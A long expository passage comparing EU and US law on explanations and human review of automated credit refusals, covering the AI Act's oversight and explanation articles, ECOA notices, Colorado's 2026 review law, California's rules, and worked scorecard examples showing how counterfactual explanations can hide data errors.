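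Because of the exception for fraud detection, a bank's credit-scoring model and the model that blocks accounts can fall under different rules. The high-risk provisions do not protect a customer whose account is blocked unless another entry in the annex applies. She keeps her rights under the GDPR and consumer protection rules, which Article 2 of the AI Act leaves unaffected.

The AI Act sets different duties for a system's "provider", which develops it and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and its "deployer", which uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

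### Does the Act rely on review after the decision?

The AI Act has two articles on human oversight. The first, reproduced as *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That period is the system's working life, so it includes the time before, during and after any one decision. Neither article supports the common claim that the Act lets software decide and relies on a person to review the decision afterwards.

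Article 14 then sets out what the overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to stop the system and, in any particular situation, to decide not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

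An underwriter who approves an applicant despite a score of 580 disregards the output before the decision, while an employee who reopens a refusal at the customer's request reverses it afterwards. The article covers both and doesn't require a bank to prefer either.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a human check before action is taken on the results of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no such rule for credit scoring, so a bank that lets its software refuse applicants without prior review does not breach the article for that reason alone.

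The second article on oversight, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but leaves it free to organise its own staff. A bank could therefore appoint three employees to check the approval rates at each score every week, with the power to halt the system, without any of them ever opening an applicant's file. A regulator could object that Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, and that software which refuses 3,000 people by itself calls for more. The bank could answer that its employees can override any individual refusal, as the Act requires. The Act does not specify how often they must do so.

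Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but a financial institution fulfils this duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Supervisors wrote many of those rules to keep banks sound, and wrong refusals seldom threaten a bank's soundness. Two other duties in Article 26 could help customers more. The bank must tell people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and it must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A reviewer could use the logs to reconstruct which data the software used, if the customer asks for a review before the bank deletes them.

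The AI Act requires a bank to have people who can change a decision, but it does not give the customer a right to have them review her case. She needs the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive for that.

### An explanation without a new decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out what a customer can claim under the AI Act. It applies when a deployer has made a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the customer must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a refusal signed by an underwriter can qualify.

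The article does not require the bank to hear her side or reconsider, even if the explanation shows her that the refusal was a mistake. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, proposes that if the explanation suggests a breach of the Act, the customer should complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. This could lead the authority to investigate the bank, but the paper does not claim that the authority would decide on her loan. In some countries she would also have had trouble finding an authority in the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), only a limited number of member states had by then notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and several had yet to appoint authorities for certain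 systems.

BEUC also wants guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. Article 86 currently requires neither.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC accepts that it does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. According to an opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. After a purely automated refusal, the customer would therefore rely on the GDPR.

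The GDPR leaves out applicants whose files go through an underwriter, but from November 2026 the Consumer Credit Directive will give them an explanation, which leaves little for Article 86 to add. A lawyer might still invoke Article 86 to learn what the underwriter contributed, since the directive concentrates on the assessment and its automated part. Otherwise the article matters chiefly for people outside the directive: a mortgage applicant whose file went through an underwriter, someone borrowing more than €100,000, or a self-employed joiner who wants a loan for his workshop and is not acting as a consumer.

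Article 86 is also harder to apply when a bank buys its scores from a credit bureau. It refers to a decision taken by the deployer, but the bureau runs the scoring system and the bank takes the decision. The bank could argue that it receives a number and uses no AI system, and the bureau could argue that it has decided nothing. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA under the GDPR, and a court might do the same here, but the two laws are worded differently.

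### What moved in 2026, and what did not

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring. This postponement covers Article 14, in Section 2, and Article 26, in Section 3. The legislators cited delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

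The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The article is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation neither changes its text nor gives it a new date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the AI Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to whatever the amendments do not postpone. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave the same date for Article 86 in a consumer manual written before the change.

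Customers may not be able to use it yet, because the amended Article 111(2) contains a transitional rule for high-risk systems that companies placed on the market or put into service before the postponed rules start to apply. The Act applies to the "operators" of those systems, a term that includes deployers, only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, companies may keep marketing such a system without additional obligations as long as its design stays the same.

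Read literally, the transitional rule exempts every scoring system that banks use today from Article 86, because all of them were in service before 2 December 2027. On that reading, the article has been in force since August 2026 without applying to any credit-scoring system. A bank could add that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which has been postponed. The customer could reasonably reply that courts are reluctant to read a law so that one of its provisions has no effect for sixteen months, and that the transitional rule is meant to spare companies from redesigning existing products, which giving an explanation does not require. The question would hardly have arisen under the original timetable, because the high-risk duties and Article 86 were to start on the same day.

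Under this rule, a bank that puts a scoring model into service in November 2027 and does not change its design would stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. Even a bank that recalculates the model's points every year from new data might argue that the design has not changed significantly.

The table compares the three laws from the position of a refused applicant.

| Law | Trigger | What the customer gets | When | From whom |
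|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban on such decisions outside three exceptions; where the contract or consent exception applies, human intervention, a chance to state her view and the right to contest the decision (a national law that authorises automation must provide the same) | The ban applies before the decision, the review after it and on request; in force since May 2018 | The firm that made the decision, which can be a credit bureau |
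| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, for consumer credit of up to €100,000 but not for buying land or buildings | An explanation, a chance to state her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | On request, with no deadline in Article 18; under national laws that apply from 20 November 2026 | The lender |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system, which includes credit scoring but not fraud detection | Notice that the bank uses the system on her, and overseers who are able to change its output; no right to a review | The bank chooses when its overseers step in; from 2 December 2027, and for older systems only after a significant change in design | The provider, which must make oversight possible, and the bank, which must assign people to it |
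| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on the output of such a system, if no other EU law gives her the explanation | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision; no new decision | After the decision, on request; formally since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not yet for any system now in use | The bank that used the system |

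## What must a US lender tell a refused borrower, and must it look again?

A US lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If it used a credit report, it must also tell her so, and she can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes with the credit bureau. But no federal law entitles her to have a person reconsider her application. Colorado will create such a right for decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they leave out most of the data that banks use for consumer loans.

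### The reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. In 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons for refusing credit, because a lender that has to explain its refusals finds it harder to hide discrimination. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains, sets out the details.

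Suppose the woman who scored 580 lives in Ohio and wants to borrow $8,000 for her car. The lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells her she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer. If she overlooks that line in the notice, she may never learn why the lender refused her.

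The reasons a US lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Unlike first direct in Britain, it has to explain what lowered the score.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. With invented averages, the comparison for our applicant might look like this:

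| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Renting or owning | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Income | 110 | 105 | +5 |
| Bureau record | 360 | 365 | −5 |
| Total | 580 | 605 | −25 |

The principal reason for refusing her is that she rents. The lender may instead compare her with the average of all applicants, which can put the factors in a different order. Either way, it does not have to tell her how many points she lost or why renting counts against her. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, as with the nurse who had recently moved house, the lender must disclose which fact triggered the rule.

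Lenders must also send the notice when they close an existing credit account or cut its limit, unless they do the same to substantially all accounts of that kind or act because the customer has fallen behind on payments. An offer of a smaller loan does not count as a refusal if the customer accepts it. ECOA covers only credit, so it does not require a bank to notify a customer when blocking her current account.

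### The credit report and the dispute

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires a separate disclosure, which lenders often put in the same letter. If a refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the lender must name the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. It must tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report and that she can dispute its contents. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

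The key factors behind a credit score do not replace the reasons ECOA requires, because a score and a lending decision can have different causes. An applicant's score may be low because she uses most of her card limits, while the lender refuses her because her income is too small for the loan.

If she finds a mistake, she can dispute it with the bureau, which must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. The bureau passes the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, which must check its records. The bureau must then correct or delete anything that is wrong or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. If the entry stays, she can add a short statement to her file.

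In the United States, the cardholder whose bureau record lacked her credit limit could dispute the entry as incomplete and have the limit added. A dispute would not help the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital, because her record is correct.

The FCRA also applies when a lender approves a loan but charges a materially worse rate because of the borrower's credit report. The lender generally has to tell her, unless it gives all its applicants their credit scores instead.

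### No duty to decide again

Once the bureau restores the missing limit, the cardholder's next application will probably go better, but the old refusal stands. She can have the bureau send the correction to any lender that received her report in the past six months. The lender may ignore the correction, because neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires it to reopen the application.

Many lenders reconsider voluntarily. Some card issuers run telephone lines where an employee can ask a refused applicant a few questions and approve her during the call. But the lender decides whether to offer this, who answers the phone and what evidence counts, and it can end the service at any time. A refused applicant can also apply again, which starts a new 30-day period but usually leaves another enquiry on her credit record.

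One provision of Regulation B comes fairly close to a right to be heard. A lender that considers credit history must, if the applicant asks, also consider information suggesting that this history does not reflect her creditworthiness. The hospital patient could send a letter from the hospital and her recent payslips. But the provision does not require a person to read her letter, and it applies while the lender is evaluating an application, so someone refused within minutes of applying online would have to apply again to use it.

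Under the CFPB's 2013 mortgage servicing rules, a homeowner who is struggling to pay can appeal if a larger servicer refuses to modify her loan, provided she asked for the change early enough before a foreclosure sale. Employees who did not make the first decision must decide the appeal. No such rule covers applicants for car loans or credit cards.

American applicants are better off than European ones in one respect. ECOA's notice goes to everyone a lender refuses, whether software or an employee made the decision, so applicants don't have to suspect a mistake to receive it. In the EU, the explanations under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive generally go only to customers who ask. But an American who learns from the notice that the lender made a mistake depends on the lender's goodwill to correct it.

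### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

A lender that uses a complex model may not know which factors caused a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that such a lender must still give specific reasons. In practice, this meant that a lender could not lawfully refuse people with a model whose refusals it could not explain.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Our applicant was refused because she rents, which is not on the list. The nearest entry, "temporary residence", would be untrue if she has rented the same flat for ten years. According to the circular, the lender must then change the form or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

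The circular also rejected vague reasons. If a model turns someone down because of her profession, the CFPB said, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed that the profession affects future earnings. Similarly, it said that a lender that cuts an existing customer's card limit because of where she shops would probably have to disclose more than "purchasing history", for instance the type of shop or the goods she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting limits because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

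According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. These included a 2022 advisory opinion on how ECOA applies to existing accounts.

The withdrawal did not repeal any of the duties described above. The 2023 circular was a policy statement that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The duty to give specific reasons is in ECOA, and the ban on citing a failed score is in Regulation B, which also counts closed accounts and reduced limits as adverse action. The official commentary still requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to repayment. The notes on the sample forms already warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the list. The CFPB's 2026 amendment of Regulation B, which removed liability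 for disparate impact, concerns discrimination, not the content of the notice.

Lenders gained room to argue about the word "specific". A lender that refuses someone because of her profession can now claim that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, with no CFPB document to contradict it. The agency also no longer signals that it will pursue such cases. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, and other federal regulators and state authorities can still enforce it. The day after the withdrawal, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, published an analysis titled *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*. The title sums up the consumer side's position, which is sound on the notice rules because the circulars took their main points from texts that remain in force.

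### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado has gone further than federal law. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other output for decisions about individuals. It applies to lending, among other fields, and the definition includes traditional scorecards because it does not require machine learning.

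Under Colorado's law, a customer may ask for a review after an "adverse outcome". This can be a refusal, the end or material reduction of a service, or a price so much worse than others get that it is likely to limit her access to the service. The software must also have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output affected the result and was more than a minor factor. An applicant whom an underwriter refused can therefore qualify if the underwriter relied on her score. In this respect the law is closer to the Consumer Credit Directive than to Article 22 of the GDPR.

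Within 30 days of such a decision, the lender must describe the software's role in it and explain the customer's rights. If she asks, it must tell her how to have wrong data corrected. It must also give her an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law requires the reviewer to be trained for the task and to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a loan could mean payslips and bank statements, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output. He or she must not default to that output, for instance by merely clicking "confirm". In the EU, the equivalent requirements come largely from regulators' guidelines.

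The customer cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The freelancer whose scorecard was a poor fit could still ask a reviewer to override the refusal, but the scorecard would not change.

Colorado excludes activities relating to technology for preventing fraud and money laundering and for complying with economic sanctions. A customer whose account the bank blocks on suspicion of fraud will therefore usually have no right to a review. The nurse refused under the bank's anti-fraud rule has a somewhat better argument, because the exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law", and no law required the bank to turn away people who had recently moved. But a court might read those words as limiting only the last items in the list, and then she would lose.

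Customers cannot enforce any of these rules themselves. Only the attorney general can act against a lender that refuses a review, and until 2030 he must normally give the lender 60 days to fix a violation first. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $20,000 per violation. For the first year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post.

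### When is a review "commercially reasonable"?

The statute doesn't define the phrase, which lenders could use to avoid reviews. The attorney general's department had to define it in rules. It published a first proposal on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October.

According to a Mondaq (2026) alert on the October draft, the factors companies would have to weigh include the size of the harm and whether it can be reversed, the value of the evidence available to the reviewer, the extra cost, the company's size, and whether it has qualified reviewers. No factor decides the matter alone. Our applicant would have a decent case against a large bank, because the 75 hours of reviews in the earlier example would be hard to call unreasonable for a bank that handles 10,000 applications. The bank could reply that she can borrow elsewhere and that her file contains nothing the software hasn't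 already used. She could weaken the second point by sending new documents.

The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. Few car loan refusals would qualify. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that a review could not change the outcome.

Under the same draft, a lender must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. It may use an outside reviewer as long as it does not influence the reviewer's individual decisions. Software covered by the law may not carry out the review, though simpler tools may organise or summarise the file.

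The August proposal also required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, according to a summary by Mondaq (2026). By October the draft called for a pause while the company corrects wrong data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Either version would help an existing customer whose card limit the bank wants to cut, because the old limit could stay in place meanwhile. Either version would do little for a refused applicant, because suspending a refusal would mean lending her the money.

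The department adopted final rules in the second half of November. These may differ in detail from the October draft. They explicitly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

### What lenders and consumer groups said about Colorado

Lenders argued most about when software "materially influences" a decision, because the right to a review depends on it. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, pointed out in its comments that many credit decisions depend on fixed policy rules, such as those on bankruptcy or a minimum credit score. The August proposal let a company show that software had played only a minor part, but the methods it allowed assumed that a person had analysed the case independently.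 AFSA objected that high-volume lending often involves no such person, and that a consistently applied rule may decide the outcome.

This is a good argument for a bankruptcy rule, which would lead to a refusal whatever the applicant's score, but a poor one for a minimum score, which the lender cannot apply until the software has calculated the applicant's score. If regulators accepted the argument for a minimum score anyway, the woman who scored 580 could lose her review because no employee had looked at her application.

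The October draft moved partway towards the industry's position by accepting consistently applied cut-offs as evidence that the software had not influenced the decision. The adopted rules still appear to cover fully automated refusals. *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that under these rules a tool may materially influence a decision if the company uses its output to decide "without meaningful human involvement".

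The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted simple if-then rules excluded from the law. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), also criticised the presumption that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful underwriter may agree with a good score for his own reasons. Agreement does prove little, but the lender has the file and the underwriter's notes, while the applicant has only a refusal letter, so it makes sense to ask the lender for the evidence. The lender can also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the underwriter independently analysed substantial primary evidence.

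Crenshaw also opposed giving customers their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to figure out how a model works. This objection is weaker for credit than for fraud detection, because the FCRA already requires lenders to disclose many of the credit scores they use.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that financial firms at the 26 October hearing complained of duplicate and possibly conflicting duties under ECOA and the FCRA. The legislature had already largely met this complaint for notices. A lender's federal notice also counts in Colorado if it contains the additional information the state requires, and a brief statement about the software and the customer's rights may be enough. Lenders have a stronger legal argument under the FCRA, which limits what states may require of companies that take adverse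 action based on credit reports. That argument might threaten Colorado's notice requirement, but it is less obviously a problem for the review, which the FCRA does not regulate.

Consumer advocates at the hearing warned against changes that would make it harder for people to understand a decision or correct the data behind it. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward but identified provisions that companies could use to evade their duties. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. In lending, the October draft's treatment of cut-offs could allow this.

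Participants also disagreed about whether to judge a review by its quality and independence or by whether the reviewer changes the result. Quality is the better test, though harder to check. If reviews were judged by results, a lender could pass by reversing a few small refusals, and an honest reviewer would fail for upholding refusals that were correct.

### The lawsuit

Business groups asked for more time, and the Chamber proposed at least a year after publication of the final rules. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. A lawsuit may delay enforcement anyway. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the case now covers the law that replaced it.

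According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion asking the federal court to block the Act, which puts its deadline in mid to late December. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The law firm notes that xAI may not file one, but if it does, a lender in Denver could refuse requests for review in January 2027 without facing immediate action, because customers have no right to sue under the Act and the attorney general would have to wait.

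### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California regulates automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, among other things, but not differences in price. They apply only to larger companies or those that handle a lot of data, such as the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.

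A company that lets software make such decisions must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. If someone opts out, the company must decide by another process, which in effect lets the customer get a human decision without first being refused by software. The company need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A lender with thousands of applications would probably prefer the appeal, because only refused applicants have a reason to use it, whereas applicants the software would have approved may also opt out.

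California's rules do not apply if a person is properly involved in the decision. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note on the rules, that person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026) that Colorado's test is broader, because its law can cover software that merely guides or assists a decision.

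For consumer loans, the exemptions in the CCPA matter more than these definitions. The Act does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That law protects what a lender learns from anyone who applies for personal or household credit, including people it refuses. The CCPA also exempts the use of credit reports to the extent that the FCRA regulates it. Together, these exemptions cover nearly everything a bank would know about our applicant if she lived in Los Angeles. Colorado's law has no equivalent gap, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) predicts that the state's rules will have wider influence as a result.

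The self-employed joiner who wants a loan for his workshop may be one of the few borrowers California's rules help. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not cover business credit, so a bank that uses software to refuse him may owe him either the opt-out or the appeal, at least for data that does not come from a credit report.

Defenders of such exemptions usually argue that federal law already regulates the data and that a second set of rules would only add cost. Financial firms argued much the same in Colorado when they asked for an exemption for credit reports. The argument is reasonable for privacy notices and data security, but not for reviews, because neither federal law entitles a refused applicant to one.

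Consumer groups also failed to secure a broad definition of automated decisions. Earlier California drafts covered software that substantially helped a person to decide. Business groups objected to the cost, and in 2025 the state's privacy agency limited the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Consumer and labour groups said companies could avoid the rules by putting a person at the end of the process. The three conditions for human involvement partly address this objection, but as with Article 22 of the GDPR, an applicant can hardly check whether her bank meets them.

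## Can a customer find an error from the explanation given?

A man with a good credit score and a high regular income applied for a credit card on a Berlin bank's website, and the bank's software rejected him without giving a specific reason. When he asked for one, the bank sent him only general information about its scoring process, according to *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023), a note on the case by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. He complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI), who fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank.

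The man knew what he had typed into the form about his income, occupation and personal details, but not what the bank had added. According to an English account by Moldova's data protection authority, NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, the software also used data from outside sources and applied criteria the bank had set beforehand. He had no way to tell whether he was refused because of a wrong entry in the outside data, a misread figure from the form or a rule he failed to meet. In BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) ("Computer says no"), the commissioner took the view that he could not usefully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. She found that the bank had breached the rules on transparency and access, and also Article 22(3).

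A financial company in Hamburg used software that rejected several customers' online card applications although they had good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain the refusals adequately. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined the company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company had improved its procedures during the investigation, and the company accepted the penalty.

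The commissioner's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the case came from complaints and that the company's replies were too general for anyone to follow. According to the report, a lender must explain which criteria its system uses when it collects the data and, if a refused applicant asks, which factors decided her own case. Only then, in the commissioner's view, can she use her rights to obtain a human review, state her view and contest the decision. She can still demand the review without knowing any reasons, but she would have little to say in it.

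The commissioners fined both lenders over their explanations, without establishing that any refusal was a mistake. A lender can have lawful reasons for turning down someone with good credit. These customers were suspicious because they already knew their credit was good. An applicant with a middling record lacks that knowledge and depends much more on what the lender tells her.

### What the Court of Justice requires

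The leading judgment on such explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau, found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the bureau had reached this result, and Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain. The bureau resisted, citing trade secrets. Even after a court ruled against the bureau, the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement considered that the bureau had already disclosed enough. The dispute went to Vienna's administrative court, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

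The Court held that the customer can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A lender can't satisfy this duty by sending her the formula or a description of every step in the calculation, because a layperson could not use either. The Court indicated that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. It linked the duty to Article 22(3), reasoning that she needs to understand the decision to comment on it and contest it.

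The Court ruled that a company may not withhold information merely by calling it a trade secret, and that national law may not generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The company must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer receives.

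This is slow for a refused borrower, who may need a regulator's decision before she has anything to put in her request for review. The Hamburg case ended more practically, with the commissioner and the company working out wording for refusals that applicants can understand and that protects the company's legitimate secrets.

According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), the judgment requires enough detail for the customer to understand the rationale and assess its fairness. That is a fair summary of the aim, but a customer can understand the rationale and still not notice that the lender applied it to the wrong figure.

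### One wrong income, three explanations

Suppose a bus driver in Leipzig applies for a €6,000 loan and uploads a payslip for €2,800 a month. The lender's software misreads the first digit and records €1,800. The scorecard gives one point for every €20 of monthly income, and its cut-off is 600 points.

| Factor | Points as recorded | Points on correct data | Average at or just above the cut-off |
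|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Renting or owning | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Income | 90 | 140 | 105 |
| Bureau record | 380 | 380 | 365 |
| Total | 580 | 630 | 605 |

The software refuses a customer who would have got the loan under the lender's own policy if it had used correct facts. The form of the explanation determines what he can find out.

The lender might send him a list of principal reasons, as US lenders do. If the lender chooses them by comparing his points with the averages in the last column, he will read that he rents his home and that his income is too low. The first reason is true, but the second would seem odd to him only if he knew that successful applicants near the cut-off typically earn about €2,100. The list doesn't include that figure, and without it many people on €2,800 would believe a lender that told them their income was too low.

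A ranking of factor weights helps him even less. He might learn that the bureau record matters most, followed by income, housing and length of employment. The ranking describes the scorecard, so every applicant gets the same one, even if the lender recorded their data incorrectly. If it prompts him to check anything, he will probably start with his bureau record, which has no errors.

The third form is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the decision. The lender writes, "With €400 more income you would have been accepted." This is correct, because €2,200 earns 110 points and brings the total to exactly 600. But the driver assumes the lender has €2,800 on file, so he concludes he needs €3,200. He may work extra shifts for a year and apply again. If the software reads the new payslip correctly, he gets the loan and thinks the extra shifts were the reason.

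If the lender had written "you would have been accepted with an income of €2,200", the customer would have spotted the mistake at once, since he already earns more. The explanation he received came from the same calculation. Following the usual advice to phrase a counterfactual as a step the customer can take therefore hides this kind of error.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the applicant's ratio of debt to income wrong. If the bank tells her the ratio that would have been low enough, she can work out that hers is already lower. But the bank's counterfactual may not concern the faulty entry. If our lender gives homeowners 65 points, it could just as truthfully tell the driver that he would have been accepted if he owned his home, which would give him no reason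 to check his income.

Huang and Grote recommend the simpler step of showing applicants the recorded data and asking whether it is correct. A line in the refusal letter such as "monthly income: €1,800" would be enough. The driver could also request a copy of his data under the GDPR, but something would have to prompt him to ask, and he might wait a month for the answer. Trade secrecy is hardly an obstacle, because the driver's income is not the lender's secret.

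Errors in a credit bureau's data are harder to catch this way, because the lender may hold only the bureau's score and not the entries behind it. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb alleges that one bureau, CRIF, collects data from address publishers, telecoms companies, banks and online platforms in ways that people often cannot trace.

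### What the model did, and whether it was right

The driver's case is an example of a more general objection. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the common explanation methods describe how a model behaves but do not give sufficient grounds for overturning one of its decisions.

Their argument starts from what a correct decision would be. Write *x* for the true facts about an applicant that the lender considers, and *p(x)* for the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The lender wants to accept her if

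*p(x)* > *τ*,

where *τ* is the lowest probability it is willing to accept. In the earlier example, where the lender broke even at ten good borrowers for each bad one, *τ* was about 91 per cent. But the lender knows neither the true probability nor, for certain, the true facts. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*, so in practice it accepts her if

*p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

The two tests can have different results because the model estimates badly or the file is wrong. A counterfactual shows only how *p̂* changes near *x̃*. It contains no information about *p* or *x*, so on its own it cannot show that the lender got either wrong.

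Defenders of explanations reply that customers can supply the missing part from their own knowledge. Suppose LIME, a method that estimates how each factor raises or lowers the model's output near an applicant's own values, shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. She would rightly find this strange. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a conflict can reveal an error, but they prove that it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases close to hers, not necessarily in her own. Even an error in her own score might not change the decision. If the model gave her a 70 per cent chance of repaying when the true figure was 80, she would still be refused at a threshold of 91.

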